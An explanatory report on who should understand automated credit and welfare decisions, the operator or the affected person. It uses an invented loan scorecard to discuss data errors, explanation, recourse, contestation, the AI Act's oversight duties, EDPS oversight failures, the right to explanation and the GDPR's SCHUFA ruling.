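# Who should understand an AI decision, the operator or the person affected by it

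## How an automated decision is made and who could understand it

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people, or to recommend decisions that a person then confirms. Banks use it to approve loans, employers to sort job applications, and public agencies to decide who qualifies for a benefit or whose claim to investigate. Some systems learn from data on past cases, while others apply rules that people wrote. Both kinds make mistakes, and a mistake can leave someone without a mortgage or a month's income, so lawmakers and designers have looked for a person who can notice and correct it.

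The two people most often named as needing to understand an automated decision are the operator and the person affected by it. The operator, such as a loan officer or a caseworker, can accept, change or reject the software's output in a case. The affected person is the one the decision is about, and in some places has a right to reasons and to contest the result. Each would need to understand something about the decision, though not necessarily the same thing. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argued that it makes little sense to ask whether a system is understandable without saying who should understand it, because people in different positions want different things from the knowledge.

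### From the file to the decision

In an invented example, a woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank's software adds up points from her file, and the bank lends to anyone with 600 or more.

| Entry in the file | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting score | 485 |
| Steady job | +100 |
| Eight years of credit history | +80 |
| Four open credit cards | −35 |
| One missed payment | −60 |
| **Total** | **570** |

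A loan applicant falls 30 points short of the credit score the bank requires, and the bank turns her down. She has never missed a payment, but her phone company mistakenly reported a bill she had paid on time as unpaid. Without that entry, she would have scored 630 and received the loan.

The total is a risk score, which estimates how likely a person is to default. Here, more points mean less risk. The threshold is 600, the score at which the decision changes. Real scorecards are longer but work the same way. Recorded facts are converted into a score, a person or a computer compares it with a threshold, and a decision follows.

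Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, write the chain as a rule: approve if p̂(x̃) > τ. Here x̃ is the facts on record, p̂ is the model's estimate of the chance that someone with those facts will repay, and τ is the threshold. The marks over the letters distinguish x̃ and p̂ from what the bank would like to know but does not have, which is x, the true facts, and p, the true chance of repayment for people with those facts. In the example, the missed payment appears in x̃ but not in x.

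The data alone can't determine the right value of τ. Raising the threshold makes the bank refuse more people who would have repaid, while lowering it makes the bank lend to more people who default. Freiesleben and colleagues call the choice an ethical one. Using a threshold also means that some decisions will turn out badly even if nobody makes an error. A borrower whose true score is 630 may lose her job the next month and default, which nobody could have predicted by understanding the decision better.

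The developer builds the software, and the deployer, here the bank, uses it to make decisions. The loan officer is the operator. An outside reviewer, such as a regulator, an auditor, a court or a university researcher, may also examine the system. Human oversight means that an operator monitors a system and can override or stop it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, sets a fairly demanding standard for this role. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an operator as someone with proper training and enough authority to override the system.

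Many people who see a system's output at work would not qualify as operators in the sense used here. In the loan scenario that Tomsett and colleagues describe, the staff who meet customers only pass on a result, while senior employees have already decided how a score determines the outcome. If the loan officer in the example may not depart from the 600-point line, she too only passes on a result, and the bank has no operator.

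It can even be unclear which step in the process is the decision. The EU's highest court faced this question in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to lenders. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the court held that a score itself counts as the automated decision when a lender relies decisively on it, even though another company produced it. The EDPS similarly advises deployers to treat a system as if it ran on its own when operators rely heavily on its recommendations.

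### Three kinds of error

The false missed payment is an error in the input data. The arithmetic was right, and the rule may be sensible. Freiesleben and colleagues list other errors of this kind: an out-of-date employment status, a duplicate entry in a credit history, and a court record that belongs to someone else with the same name.

The applicant is best placed to notice a missed payment recorded in error, because she knows she paid and has a bank statement to prove it. But she can't use that knowledge until she learns what is in her file, and people usually see only the parts they filled in themselves. The loan officer sees the file but can't tell a false missed payment from a real one on the screen. However, the officer handles many applications. If ten applicants in a month have unpaid bills from the same phone company, an alert officer might notice the pattern, which no applicant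 could see alone, and suspect the company's records.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, that an applicant can tell a loan officer about a mistake in her credit file, while an automated process may give her no such chance. An officer in that role needs to listen and to have the power to correct the file, but hardly needs to know how the model works.

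Suppose instead that she did miss the payment, so 570 is the correct score for what is in the file. She has also paid her rent on time for six years, which is relevant, but the scorecard has no line for rent. Freiesleben and colleagues compare this to a student accused of cheating who brings in her handwritten notes and early drafts. A professor can take them into account, but a model with a fixed list of inputs cannot use evidence outside that list.

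Missing facts are harder to deal with than wrong ones. If a payment was wrongly recorded as missed, correcting the record raises the applicant's score by 60 points and settles the matter. Six years of rent payments have no set value in points, so someone has to judge what they are worth, and the applicant has to argue that they are worth at least 30. She knows about the payments but may not realise that they matter, or that nobody asked about them. An operator with discretion could take them into account, but only after learning of them.

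Collecting every such fact that might be relevant would be expensive and intrusive for the bank to do. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* reports that some philosophers and lawyers think a decision-maker may stop looking when the burden outweighs the benefit. The same chapter adds a reply that seems right for this case. The applicant could often volunteer the information with almost no burden on anyone, so it is much harder to defend a bank that refuses to consider it than one that doesn't look for it.

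The remaining kind of error is a bad rule that gives a whole group the wrong score. Suppose the scorecard takes 40 points from anyone who has moved home three times in five years, because frequent movers default more often on average. Soldiers move because the army posts them elsewhere, but the scorecard does not use their occupation, even though it is in the file. The lender refuses a soldier with 580 points, although soldiers with that score repay as reliably as other people with 620. Every fact on record is true and the points are added correctly, but the estimate, p̂, is wrong.

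The soldier is unlikely to find out that the rule is bad, because she knows her own finances but not how other soldiers repay. The loan officer may suspect it after seeing twenty soldiers refused, but officers see applications and seldom learn how the loans turn out years later. To show that the rule is bad, someone has to pool records and compare how often soldiers and other borrowers with the same score repaid. Even the bank's analysts have no repayment data on the applicants it refused, since those applicants never got a loan.

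An American healthcare system used software to choose patients for a programme of extra care, and the software ranked them by predicted cost. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that it underestimated how much Black patients would benefit, because equally sick Black patients had cost less to treat. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* cautions that judging such a rule requires knowing its purpose. If the healthcare system simply wanted to save money, then cost was the correct thing to predict, and the objection is to the goal.

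Whether a problem looks like a missing fact or a bad rule depends partly on who is looking at it. The applicant sees that the bank never asked about her rent record, while an analyst with all the files may find that a scorecard with no line for rent underrates every tenant with a short credit history. The EDPS recommends that deployers collect feedback from the people their systems affect, who notice things that developers and auditors often can't see. Repeated complaints about rent, for example, could prompt the analyst to check the data.

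Evidence about a whole group is less useful in an individual case. An audit might find disparate impact, meaning that a rule which does not mention a protected group still leads to worse outcomes for it. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, observes that an applicant cannot use such an aggregate finding to contest her own refusal. It establishes that some people in her group got the wrong answer, and she may or may not be one of them. The remedy is to change the rule. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation for *Two Means to an End Goal*. Some of them separated individual from collective challenges for this reason, and one described collective challenges as "contesting decision patterns rather than individual decisions".

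### Explanation, recourse and contestation

An explanation, in what follows, is an account of which facts about a person led to the result, and how. The table of points is a complete one. A counterfactual explanation is a statement of what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Software can produce these by searching for small changes to the file that flip the result, and there is usually more than one. Two are true of the applicant:

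- With no missed payment on record, she would have scored 630 and the bank would have lent.
- With two open credit cards instead of four, she would have scored 605 and the bank would have lent.

The bank could send her either sentence, with very different results. The one about credit cards invites recourse, which means changing her own circumstances to get a better decision next time. Ustun, Spangher and Liu, in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018), defined it as a person's ability to get the result she wants from a fixed model. Some facts can't be changed in the direction a person needs, since nobody can become younger or lose a doctorate. But closing two cards is easy, so she closes them, applies again and gets her loan.

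The applicant can use the sentence about the missed payment for contestation, which means showing that the decision was wrong and having it reversed. She sends in her bank statement, and the bank deletes the entry and reverses the first refusal. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, write that recourse aims at a future decision and contestation at a past one. Someone who takes recourse also accepts that the bank judged her correctly, while someone who contests the decision suspects that it did not. If the applicant follows the advice about her cards, she gets a loan, but the false missed payment stays on her record, where the next lender will find it.

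Even a full explanation may not be enough for her to challenge the decision successfully. If the bank sends her the whole table, she will understand the decision as well as anyone at the bank does. But Stewart lists five points at which a challenge can break down, and the table removes only the first, which is not knowing why the decision went as it did. She may still have no way to check the entry, for instance because the bank will not tell her which company reported it. If she can check it, there may be nobody to appeal to. If there is an appeals desk, it may have no standard for what counts as proof, or its staff may agree with her and leave the record unchanged.

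Among 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions, Stewart found four in which the organisation gave a detailed explanation but the person never got access to the evidence behind it. All four challenges failed. Four is a very small number, one researcher coded all the cases, and disputes that reach a court are not typical of disputes in general. But the argument from the loan example does not depend on the number of cases.

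Conversely, a person can sometimes contest a decision without understanding the model at all. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records show the wrong debt-to-income ratio. The right counterfactual would expose the error, but the bank has no way of knowing which one that is. It would be much simpler to show Aisha her record and ask whether it is correct. One of the experts who spoke to Schmude and colleagues held that "contesting presupposes understanding", which is true but incomplete, because what has to be understood depends on the error. Aisha only needs to understand one line in her file, whereas contesting a bad rule requires understanding how the model behaves across thousands of people. Huang and Grote leave judging a model as a whole to experts, with the public entitled to an assurance that they have done it.

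All of this takes time and money. An officer who reads each file properly gets through fewer. A bank that sends out full reasons has to answer the replies, and one expert in the interviews warned that a benefits agency that did this well would be "submerged by requests and contestation". Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may also fear that applicants who understand the score will game it, and Huang and Grote add that people who are already well off are the most likely to succeed. Applicants also spend evenings on paperwork they may not understand. These demands raise the question of who should understand a decision, and for what purpose.

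## The case for placing understanding with the operator

An operator can correct a decision before it does any harm. If a loan officer finds that a missed payment on an applicant's record is false, the bank can still lend the same day. An applicant can contest a refusal only after it is made, and by then she may have lost the car or flat she needed the money for. The European Data Protection Supervisor considers oversight most consequential while a system is running, because a person can still step in before the output takes effect.

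The officer also knows things that an applicant would have to learn from scratch. Overseers have to judge whether a system's outputs are right, so they are usually people who know the field, as Faas, Kerstan and colleagues explain in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025). A bank can train twenty officers once, and each will use the training on thousands of files. An officer who knows the scorecard also knows where to look for errors. A false missed payment lowers the score by 60 points, so on its own it can turn an approval into a refusal only if the recorded score is between 540 and 599. She can check the missed payments in that band first.

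A named officer with the power to change a decision can also answer for it, and Faas and colleagues count accountability among the ethical reasons for oversight. But the EDPS borrows the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zones" for operators who absorb the blame for a failure as the front of a car absorbs a crash. It's fair to hold the officer responsible only if she had the time and the power to decide differently, and otherwise the bank is responsible.

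The argument about burden is strongest for public benefits. Recital 58 of the EU's AI Act (Future of Life Institute online edition) describes people who apply for benefits as "typically dependent on those benefits and services" and vulnerable in relation to the authority. A man having chemotherapy whose sickness benefit stops may not open the letter, let alone write an appeal. A caseworker who checks every file before a payment stops protects people who would never use their right to contest the decision, as well as those who would.

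Explaining decisions to the people affected can also help some of them game the system, by changing what it measures without changing what it is meant to detect. Suppose a benefits agency's software flags any claim made less than 30 days after a change of bank account. If the agency explains this rule to everyone it flags, fraudsters will learn to wait 30 days. The agency can avoid this by explaining the rule only to its caseworkers.

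The strength of this argument depends on what people could do with the reason. If a bank reveals that a missed payment lowers a score by 60 points, the obvious response is to pay on time, which the bank wants anyway. But if it reveals that closing two credit cards may raise a score, people could close them without becoming more likely to repay. Even in a fraud check, the argument justifies hiding only the detail that triggered the check. The agency could still show a claimant her whole record and ask whether it is correct. An honest claimant could then point out that the agency has the wrong account, and a fraudster would learn little. Secrecy also allows a bad rule to last longer, because the people it affects can't describe it to anyone.

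### What the AI Act asks of the bank

The main legal design of this kind is the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 but applies in stages. It sets its heaviest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III (reproduced in SpringLex, 2024) includes systems that evaluate creditworthiness and those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. The Act covers software that infers from its inputs how to produce an output, so this report assumes that the bank's points come from a model trained on past loans. A scorecard that someone simply wrote down might not be covered.

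The credit entry exempts systems that detect financial fraud, which fits poorly with the argument about gaming. A bank has the best reason to keep its rules from the public when it is detecting fraud, so a well-informed operator matters most there, yet this entry does not require the bank to have one.

A bank can't avoid the duties for high-risk AI systems by putting a person at the end of the process. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the European Commission's draft guidelines, under which human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk".

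The duties are mainly in three articles. *Article 13* covers what the provider, the Act's word for the developer, must tell the deployer. The system must come with instructions that cover its purpose, its tested accuracy and the known circumstances that could make it less accurate or put people's rights at risk. The instructions must also describe the measures for human oversight and, where relevant, how to collect and read the system's logs. Some items are required only "when appropriate", including how the system performs for particular groups and what input data it needs. The item on groups could matter most for the soldier whom the scorecard underrates. If the provider had compared soldiers with other borrowers and reported the result, the bank would know about the problem before refusing anyone. The aim, according to *Recital 72*, is to enable deployers to understand how the system works,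 and Article 13 does not require anyone to give the applicant information.

*Article 14* is about the person who oversees the system. The provider must supply the system in such a way that this person can do five things, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limitations properly, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it
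- interpret the output correctly, using whatever tools for interpretation are available
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or halt it safely, with a "stop" button or something similar

In the loan case, the officer would open the application and see a score of 570 against a threshold of 600, with the table of points beside it because a total alone is hard to interpret. To guard against automation bias, the system might prompt her for her own view before showing the score. She would see from the table that the missed payment accounts for the whole shortfall, and she would know from the instructions and her training that phone companies sometimes report bills wrongly. She would ring the applicant, look at the bank statement and approve the loan. If the same phone company kept appearing in such cases,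 she could stop the scoring until someone had checked the company's records.

The telephone call exposes the error, but Article 14 does not mention such a call. An officer could have all five abilities and still refuse the loan because the missed payment looks entirely plausible. The article makes it possible for her to override the score but does not say when she should. One officer is enough for a loan decision, but for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Some policing and border uses are exempt from this requirement.

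Article 26 requires the deployer, here the bank, to give the oversight role to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them. A bank that forbade its officers to lend to anyone scoring below 600 points would seem to fall short of the requirement for authority.

The bank must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk of the kind the Act defines, it must suspend the system and tell the provider and the authorities. As a financial institution, the bank satisfies the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law. Where the bank controls the input data, it must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. This standard applies to the data as a whole, so the data could easily meet it despite a false entry about one woman's phone bill. The bank must also tell applicants that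 it is using a high-risk system on them. Article 86 separately gives them a right to an explanation.

A regulator would find some of this hard to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing can't easily handle a requirement for effective oversight. An inspector can confirm that a stop button exists, but it is much harder to confirm that an officer remains aware of her tendency to trust the score. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the Act makes providers responsible for enabling this awareness, and so does too little about how design and context cause the bias. If the bank gives an officer four minutes per file, she will rely on the score regardless of the provider's manual.

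### The delay to December 2027

Lenders are not yet bound by these duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems such as credit scoring. For systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices, it postponed them to 2 August 2028.

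The amendment's preamble gives practical reasons for the delay. The technical standards on how to comply, the official guidance and the national enforcement authorities were all late, and keeping the original deadline would have raised compliance costs by more than lawmakers thought justified. According to the law firm Cooley, industry and member states had both raised concerns about the timetable. In May 2026, less than three months before that deadline, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) still described guidelines on meeting the high-risk requirements as future work.

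The delay did not weaken Articles 13, 14 and 26. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the amendment's changes, and none of them alters these articles. The amendment did soften a more general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support" their staff's knowledge of AI, but they need not guarantee any particular level of it. An overseer of a high-risk system will still need the competence that Article 26 requires.

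The treatment of older systems may matter more than the new date. If the invented bank's scorecard is already in use before 2 December 2027, the Act's high-risk duties will not apply to it until someone significantly changes its design. The provider can also keep selling the same model to other banks after that date. Public authorities must make their older systems comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits claimant could therefore wait almost four more years for an overseer with the abilities described in Article 14, and a loan applicant could wait longer. EU data protection law already restricts decisions made without meaningful human involvement, but it is much less specific about what the human must be able to do.

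### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The EDPS supports human oversight, but its 2025 paper is mostly about why oversight so often fails. The paper lists twelve assumptions that the EDPS considers mistaken or too optimistic, and illustrates each with a case. Two are about technology, seven are about how people and systems interact, and three are about people.

| Assumption | What happened in the EDPS's example |
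|---|---|
| The system will only meet conditions its designers expected | A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | A British symptom checker missed signs of heart attacks |
| Automation leaves human judgement unaffected | Radiologists read mammograms less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong |
| Decisions aren't automated if a person supervises | Police in Durham, England, frequently followed a tool's reoffending scores |
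| Operators have the authority to decide | An advisory group had no power to alter the algorithm behind England's 2020 exam grades |
| People and machines do better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override software that pushed the nose down |
| Operators have the means to override | Polish job-centre advisers had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines |
| Transparency and explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose treatments less accurately when wrong advice came with a simple explanation |
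| Oversight makes up for a poor system | Many cancer doctors lacked the time or tools to challenge IBM Watson's advice |
| Operators know what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked training in a tool that predicts domestic violence |
| Operators are able to do it | The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching television when it killed a pedestrian |
| Operators have fitting intentions | Australian welfare staff worked to targets that put volume before accuracy |

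Several of these cases differ greatly from a loan office, where an officer has an afternoon to decide rather than a pilot's few seconds. The Polish case is much more similar. Between 2014 and 2019, job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could officially change the category, but they could barely use this power. Besides the workloads and missing guidelines, some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared questions from above.

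The assumption about explanations is the most relevant to giving operators understanding. The EDPS points out that explanations usually describe how a system behaves in routine cases and may not reveal that it is unreliable in an unusual one. The loan officer's table of points explains the calculation perfectly, but that clarity might only make her more confident in the wrong answer. Experiments on reviewers can test whether operators who understand a system catch its mistakes.

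The EDPS also quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that organisations install automation because it does a job better than a person, and then ask a person to check that it is working. This is a serious problem for the bad rule about frequent movers, because an officer has little chance of estimating repayment better than a model trained on thousands of loans. It is less of a problem for a false entry, because she can check whether someone paid a phone bill without having to outperform the model.

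The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. The operator needs the means to intervene, access to the information required to evaluate a decision, enough agency to override it when appropriate, and "fitting intentions", meaning she is actually trying to prevent unfair or harmful outcomes. Only the second condition concerns understanding, so a bank could explain its scorecard clearly to its officers and still fail the other three.

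Most of the practical advice follows from these conditions. Deployers should give operators enough time for each case and make sure nobody fears punishment for overriding the system. Training should include examples of the system's mistakes, which can reduce automation bias. A second person can review important decisions, ideally without seeing the operator's answer. The EDPS also describes a method from airport security, where software adds fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage to keep screeners alert and show them what they missed. A bank could do the same with invented loan files that contain a known error, and keep a record of how many of these errors its officers find.

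All this is expensive, and checking everything is also unpleasant. Faas and colleagues ran four workshops in which small groups of psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI that marked student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak or to concentrate on borderline marks. These were short exercises with a handful of people, designed to produce ideas for better screens, so they don't show how many errors a professional would catch. But a loan officer with a long queue would face much the same choice, and it is probably sensible to check selected files properly, even though this leaves some applicants without a real review.

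### Whose side the operator is on

The weakest premise in the case for the operator is that she, like the applicant, wants the decision to be right. The loan officer works for the bank. If she overrides a score of 570 and the borrower defaults, the loan is on her record, but nobody will find out if she accepts the score and refuses someone who would have repaid. So even an officer who understands the scorecard perfectly has a reason not to overturn refusals.

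Some evidence that this happens comes from experiments described by the EDPS. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran them with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, some from a system without that design, and some received none. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. The study concerned discrimination between groups, so it doesn't show that an officer would ignore a false entry once she had found it. It does suggest that placing her between the applicant and the machine won't by itself make her the applicant's advocate.

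From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported, and often sent debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but more explanation of the software would not have helped them do so. In the EDPS's account, they already had the power and the understanding to override the notices, but management wanted volume, and many employees processed them without a proper review.

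Levitina (2024) makes the same point about the law in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*. Putting a person into the process does not guarantee that anyone considers the interests of the people it affects, and those people can't influence the quality of their reviewer. For example, an applicant can't ask for an officer who has more time or whose manager is less anxious.

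Defenders of the operator can reasonably reply that the interests overlap more than the examples suggest, since a bank loses money when it turns away a good customer. Where they diverge, the deployer can change the incentives. It can drop targets for speed and review a sample of refusals as carefully as it reviews defaults, so that wrong refusals also count against someone. The EDPS goes further and recommends "institutionalised distrust", an approach that the legal scholar Johann Laux has developed for AI oversight. It assumes that operators will sometimes be biased or self-interested. Organisations would have to justify using a system at all, rotate the people who supervise it, involve several people in decisions, publish tests of how well their oversight works, and answer for it in court.

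This seems right, but it changes the position it defends. It treats the operator as someone who needs supervising rather than as a sufficient safeguard, which is close to where Ben Green's criticism of human oversight policies begins. The EDPS itself cites a study indicating that institutionalised distrust may fail if the organisation's own norms are biased. The feedback that the EDPS wants deployers to collect can help operators only if the people affected know enough to complain, and an applicant who never hears about the missed payment has nothing to report.

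## The case for giving understanding to the affected person

The refused applicant could disprove the missed payment as soon as she learned it was on her record, and she also knows what her file leaves out. Some designs therefore give her the means to understand the decision, through a right to reasons and a right to contest the result.

The applicant also has more reason to look for errors than anyone at the bank. Suppose that a good loan earns the bank €500, and that properly checking a refused application takes €40 of an officer's time. If one refusal in twenty rests on an error, the bank spends €800 on checks to gain €500, so a bank that cares only about profit won't check. The applicant has only one file to check, and she may lose the car she drives to work if the refusal stands. This imbalance is common because an organisation that makes a mistake seldom suffers most of the harm.

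A loan applicant has a motive to expose only the errors that hurt her. She will complain if her file wrongly records a missed payment, but she has no reason to report a real one that it omits. Relying on affected people therefore corrects wrongful refusals but leaves wrongful approvals uncorrected, although banks discover some of them when borrowers default.

Another argument is that those with power over others owe them reasons, regardless of how many errors people find. *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, a notice from the AI ethics research group MINT, summarises the philosopher Seth Lazar's version. Lazar argues that people must be able to know about and challenge the power that governs them, and that opaque software may make this impossible. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh has developed a detailed argument of this kind.

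### Vredenburgh's argument from informed self-advocacy

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2021) begins with Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest and execute Josef K. without telling him the charge. Vredenburgh then describes a real case from Washington, D.C., which in 2009 introduced a statistical model to rate its teachers and help decide whom to dismiss. The model was complex and its developer kept the details private, so dismissed teachers could find nobody to explain the result. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify using "a measure for which you are unable to provide an explanation".

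The argument for a right to explanation has five steps:

1. People have a right to something if it protects a weighty and widespread interest from a threat, if nothing else protects that interest better, and if nobody could reasonably reject the cost.
2. People have such an interest in informed self-advocacy, the ability to speak up for themselves and pursue their goals within an institution's rules.
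3. Decisions that nobody explains threaten this interest.
4. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information do.
5. Organisations can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.

Informed self-advocacy combines the abilities to influence the rules, plan ahead to meet them, and hold the decision-maker to account for mistakes. Planning ahead is close to recourse, and accountability is close to contestation. Vredenburgh argues that planning depends on accountability. Saving for two years towards a deposit makes little sense if the mortgage application could be rejected over a false entry that nobody would correct.

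The interest is weighty only in institutions that are hierarchical, meaning that some people make and apply the rules for others, and non-voluntary, meaning that people can't reasonably stay out of them. On this view, a friend who declines to lend someone money owes no explanation, but a bank may owe one. Although nobody is forced to borrow, living without credit can mean going without a home or an education.

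The fourth step needs the most defence, because evidence of wrongdoing might seem to be enough. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skill jobs for which he was qualified. The employers all used personality tests, and all of them turned him down. About eighteen months after Behm was diagnosed with bipolar disorder, a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father filed a discrimination complaint based on that one fact.

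But Behm's father was a retired lawyer, and Vredenburgh thinks that most people with the same evidence would not have seen that they had a case. Some employers, for example, use credit scores as a sign of trustworthiness. A woman who learns only that she was rejected for a job because of her credit score doesn't know that the employer used it this way, or that it is a doubtful guide to trustworthiness. To object, she needs to know why the employer considers the score relevant. Vredenburgh calls this a normative explanation, one that gives the rule and the main reasons for it.

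To plan, people need a causal explanation, which describes what they generally have to do to get the result that the rule rewards. A bank might explain that borrowers with small debts relative to their income repay more often. This partly answers the worry about gaming, because someone who acts on the explanation becomes a better borrower instead of merely looking like one.

For either kind of explanation, Vredenburgh thinks an account of how an organisation tends to decide is often enough. The explanation does not have to reconstruct how the software reached 570 points for one applicant. The example is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which took a welfare recipient's income for the year and spread it evenly over every fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight, including the ones when they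 were out of work and claiming benefits. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without knowing how the agency had produced their own notice.

That works for a bad rule that affects everyone in the same position, but it doesn't fully solve the loan applicant's problem. If she learns only that the bank counts missed payments, she will think the rule can't have affected her, because she has never missed one. She also needs to see her own record, so a right to explanation has to come with a right of access to the data.

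A short general explanation may be too crude to help anyone, but one written for each person would require the organisation to collect more data and document every detail. Vredenburgh proposes requiring only a high-level description of the rules and giving people free access to experts who help them use it. Welfare caseworkers used to provide some of this help. When Indiana automated its welfare decisions, claimants received notices that cited a "failure to cooperate", and a state senator observed that people who would once have rung their caseworker no longer had anyone to call.

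A free expert has knowledge like the operator's but works for the affected person. Because she sees many cases, she might suspect a bad rule, such as the one about frequent movers, but she would need the bank's data to prove it. Vredenburgh considers the cost tolerable because most of what such experts need to know concerns the institution rather than the individual case, but gives no figures. In a country with millions of benefit claimants, the experts might cost far more than the explanations.

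Some models may be too complex for any simple description of them to be accurate. Vredenburgh would forbid an opaque procedure for high-stakes decisions that impose a harm or withhold something people are entitled to, if people had no chance to understand how to meet its rules. For decisions that hand out benefits, such as jobs, a more abstract explanation may be enough, provided that everyone competes on roughly equal terms.

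### The denial that such a right exists

Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg reject most of this case in "No Right to an Explanation". According to MINT's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, they accept that explanations sometimes matter but argue that a general right to one is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

The applicant can contest the false missed payment without any account of the model, which supports the objection that she doesn't need to understand the decision. But she won't know to mention her six years of rent payments unless the rule is explained to her.

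Huang and Grote place Karlan and Kugelberg among critics who think that the right to explanation demands more transparency than service industries, public policy or even good science provide. If they are correct, the right would hold software to a stricter standard than people, since a loan officer who refuses someone on instinct rarely has to account for the instinct. This objection is weaker against Vredenburgh, whose right applies to any powerful institution, whether or not it uses computers, and covers the rules rather than a full history of each decision. But Vredenburgh's treatment of very complex models remains demanding. A benefits agency might have to give up its most accurate model because nobody can summarise it, which would be a much greater burden than sending letters.

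Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the right has the wrong target, because people's reasons for wanting explanations call for something automated systems can hardly provide. Taylor recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. This approach is better for the soldiers, whose problem shows up in repayment figures. It does little for the woman falsely recorded as missing a payment, because a scorecard that performs well on average can still be wrong about her.

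The denial holds for a right to have someone explain the inner workings of every model to everyone it affects, but not for a narrower right of people facing serious decisions to see their records, learn the rule and the reasons for it, and appeal. Informed self-advocacy may not fully justify this narrower right, though. Huang and Grote report that several philosophers think it needs support from other values, and that others doubt whether laypeople have the statistical knowledge to use algorithmic explanations. The man having chemotherapy can't advocate for himself this month, however well the agency explains its decision, but he still has a claim to a correct one.

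### What the GDPR grants

The European version of the right comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

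Article 15 lets people obtain the data that an organisation holds about them. Under Article 15(1)(h), they can also find out whether it makes automated decisions of this kind and receive "meaningful information about the logic involved". Neither article mentions an explanation of a particular decision. Recital 71, in the law's preamble, includes one among the safeguards, but recitals only help interpret a law and can't create a right by themselves.

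Scholars were disputing the GDPR's phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" before the law applied. In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that it would not. They argued that lawmakers had left that right out of the binding text, and that Article 15 required only a general description of how the system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that information is meaningful only if the person can do something with it, such as contest the decision.

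If Wachter and her colleagues were right, the bank could send every applicant the same leaflet listing what it considers: jobs, credit history, open cards and missed payments. If Selbst and Powles were right, the bank would have to tell this applicant enough to discover that a missed payment had caused her rejection.

### SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The EU's Court of Justice has since decided two cases that strengthen the affected person's position. In the earlier one, a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it had not made the decision, because lenders choose their own customers.

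This led the court to rule in December 2023, in case C-634/21, that a score itself counts as the decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. In the case before the court, a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The court was concerned about a gap in protection, because SCHUFA, which knew how it had calculated the score, denied making a decision, and the lender that made the decision couldn't explain the score. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, which protects people even if they never invoke it.

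The ruling makes it harder for a deployer to use an operator as a formality. A bank is probably still covered by Article 22 if its officer signs every refusal that the score suggests. It is less clear whether the article applies when officers overrule one score in ten, because the court set no threshold for excessive reliance.

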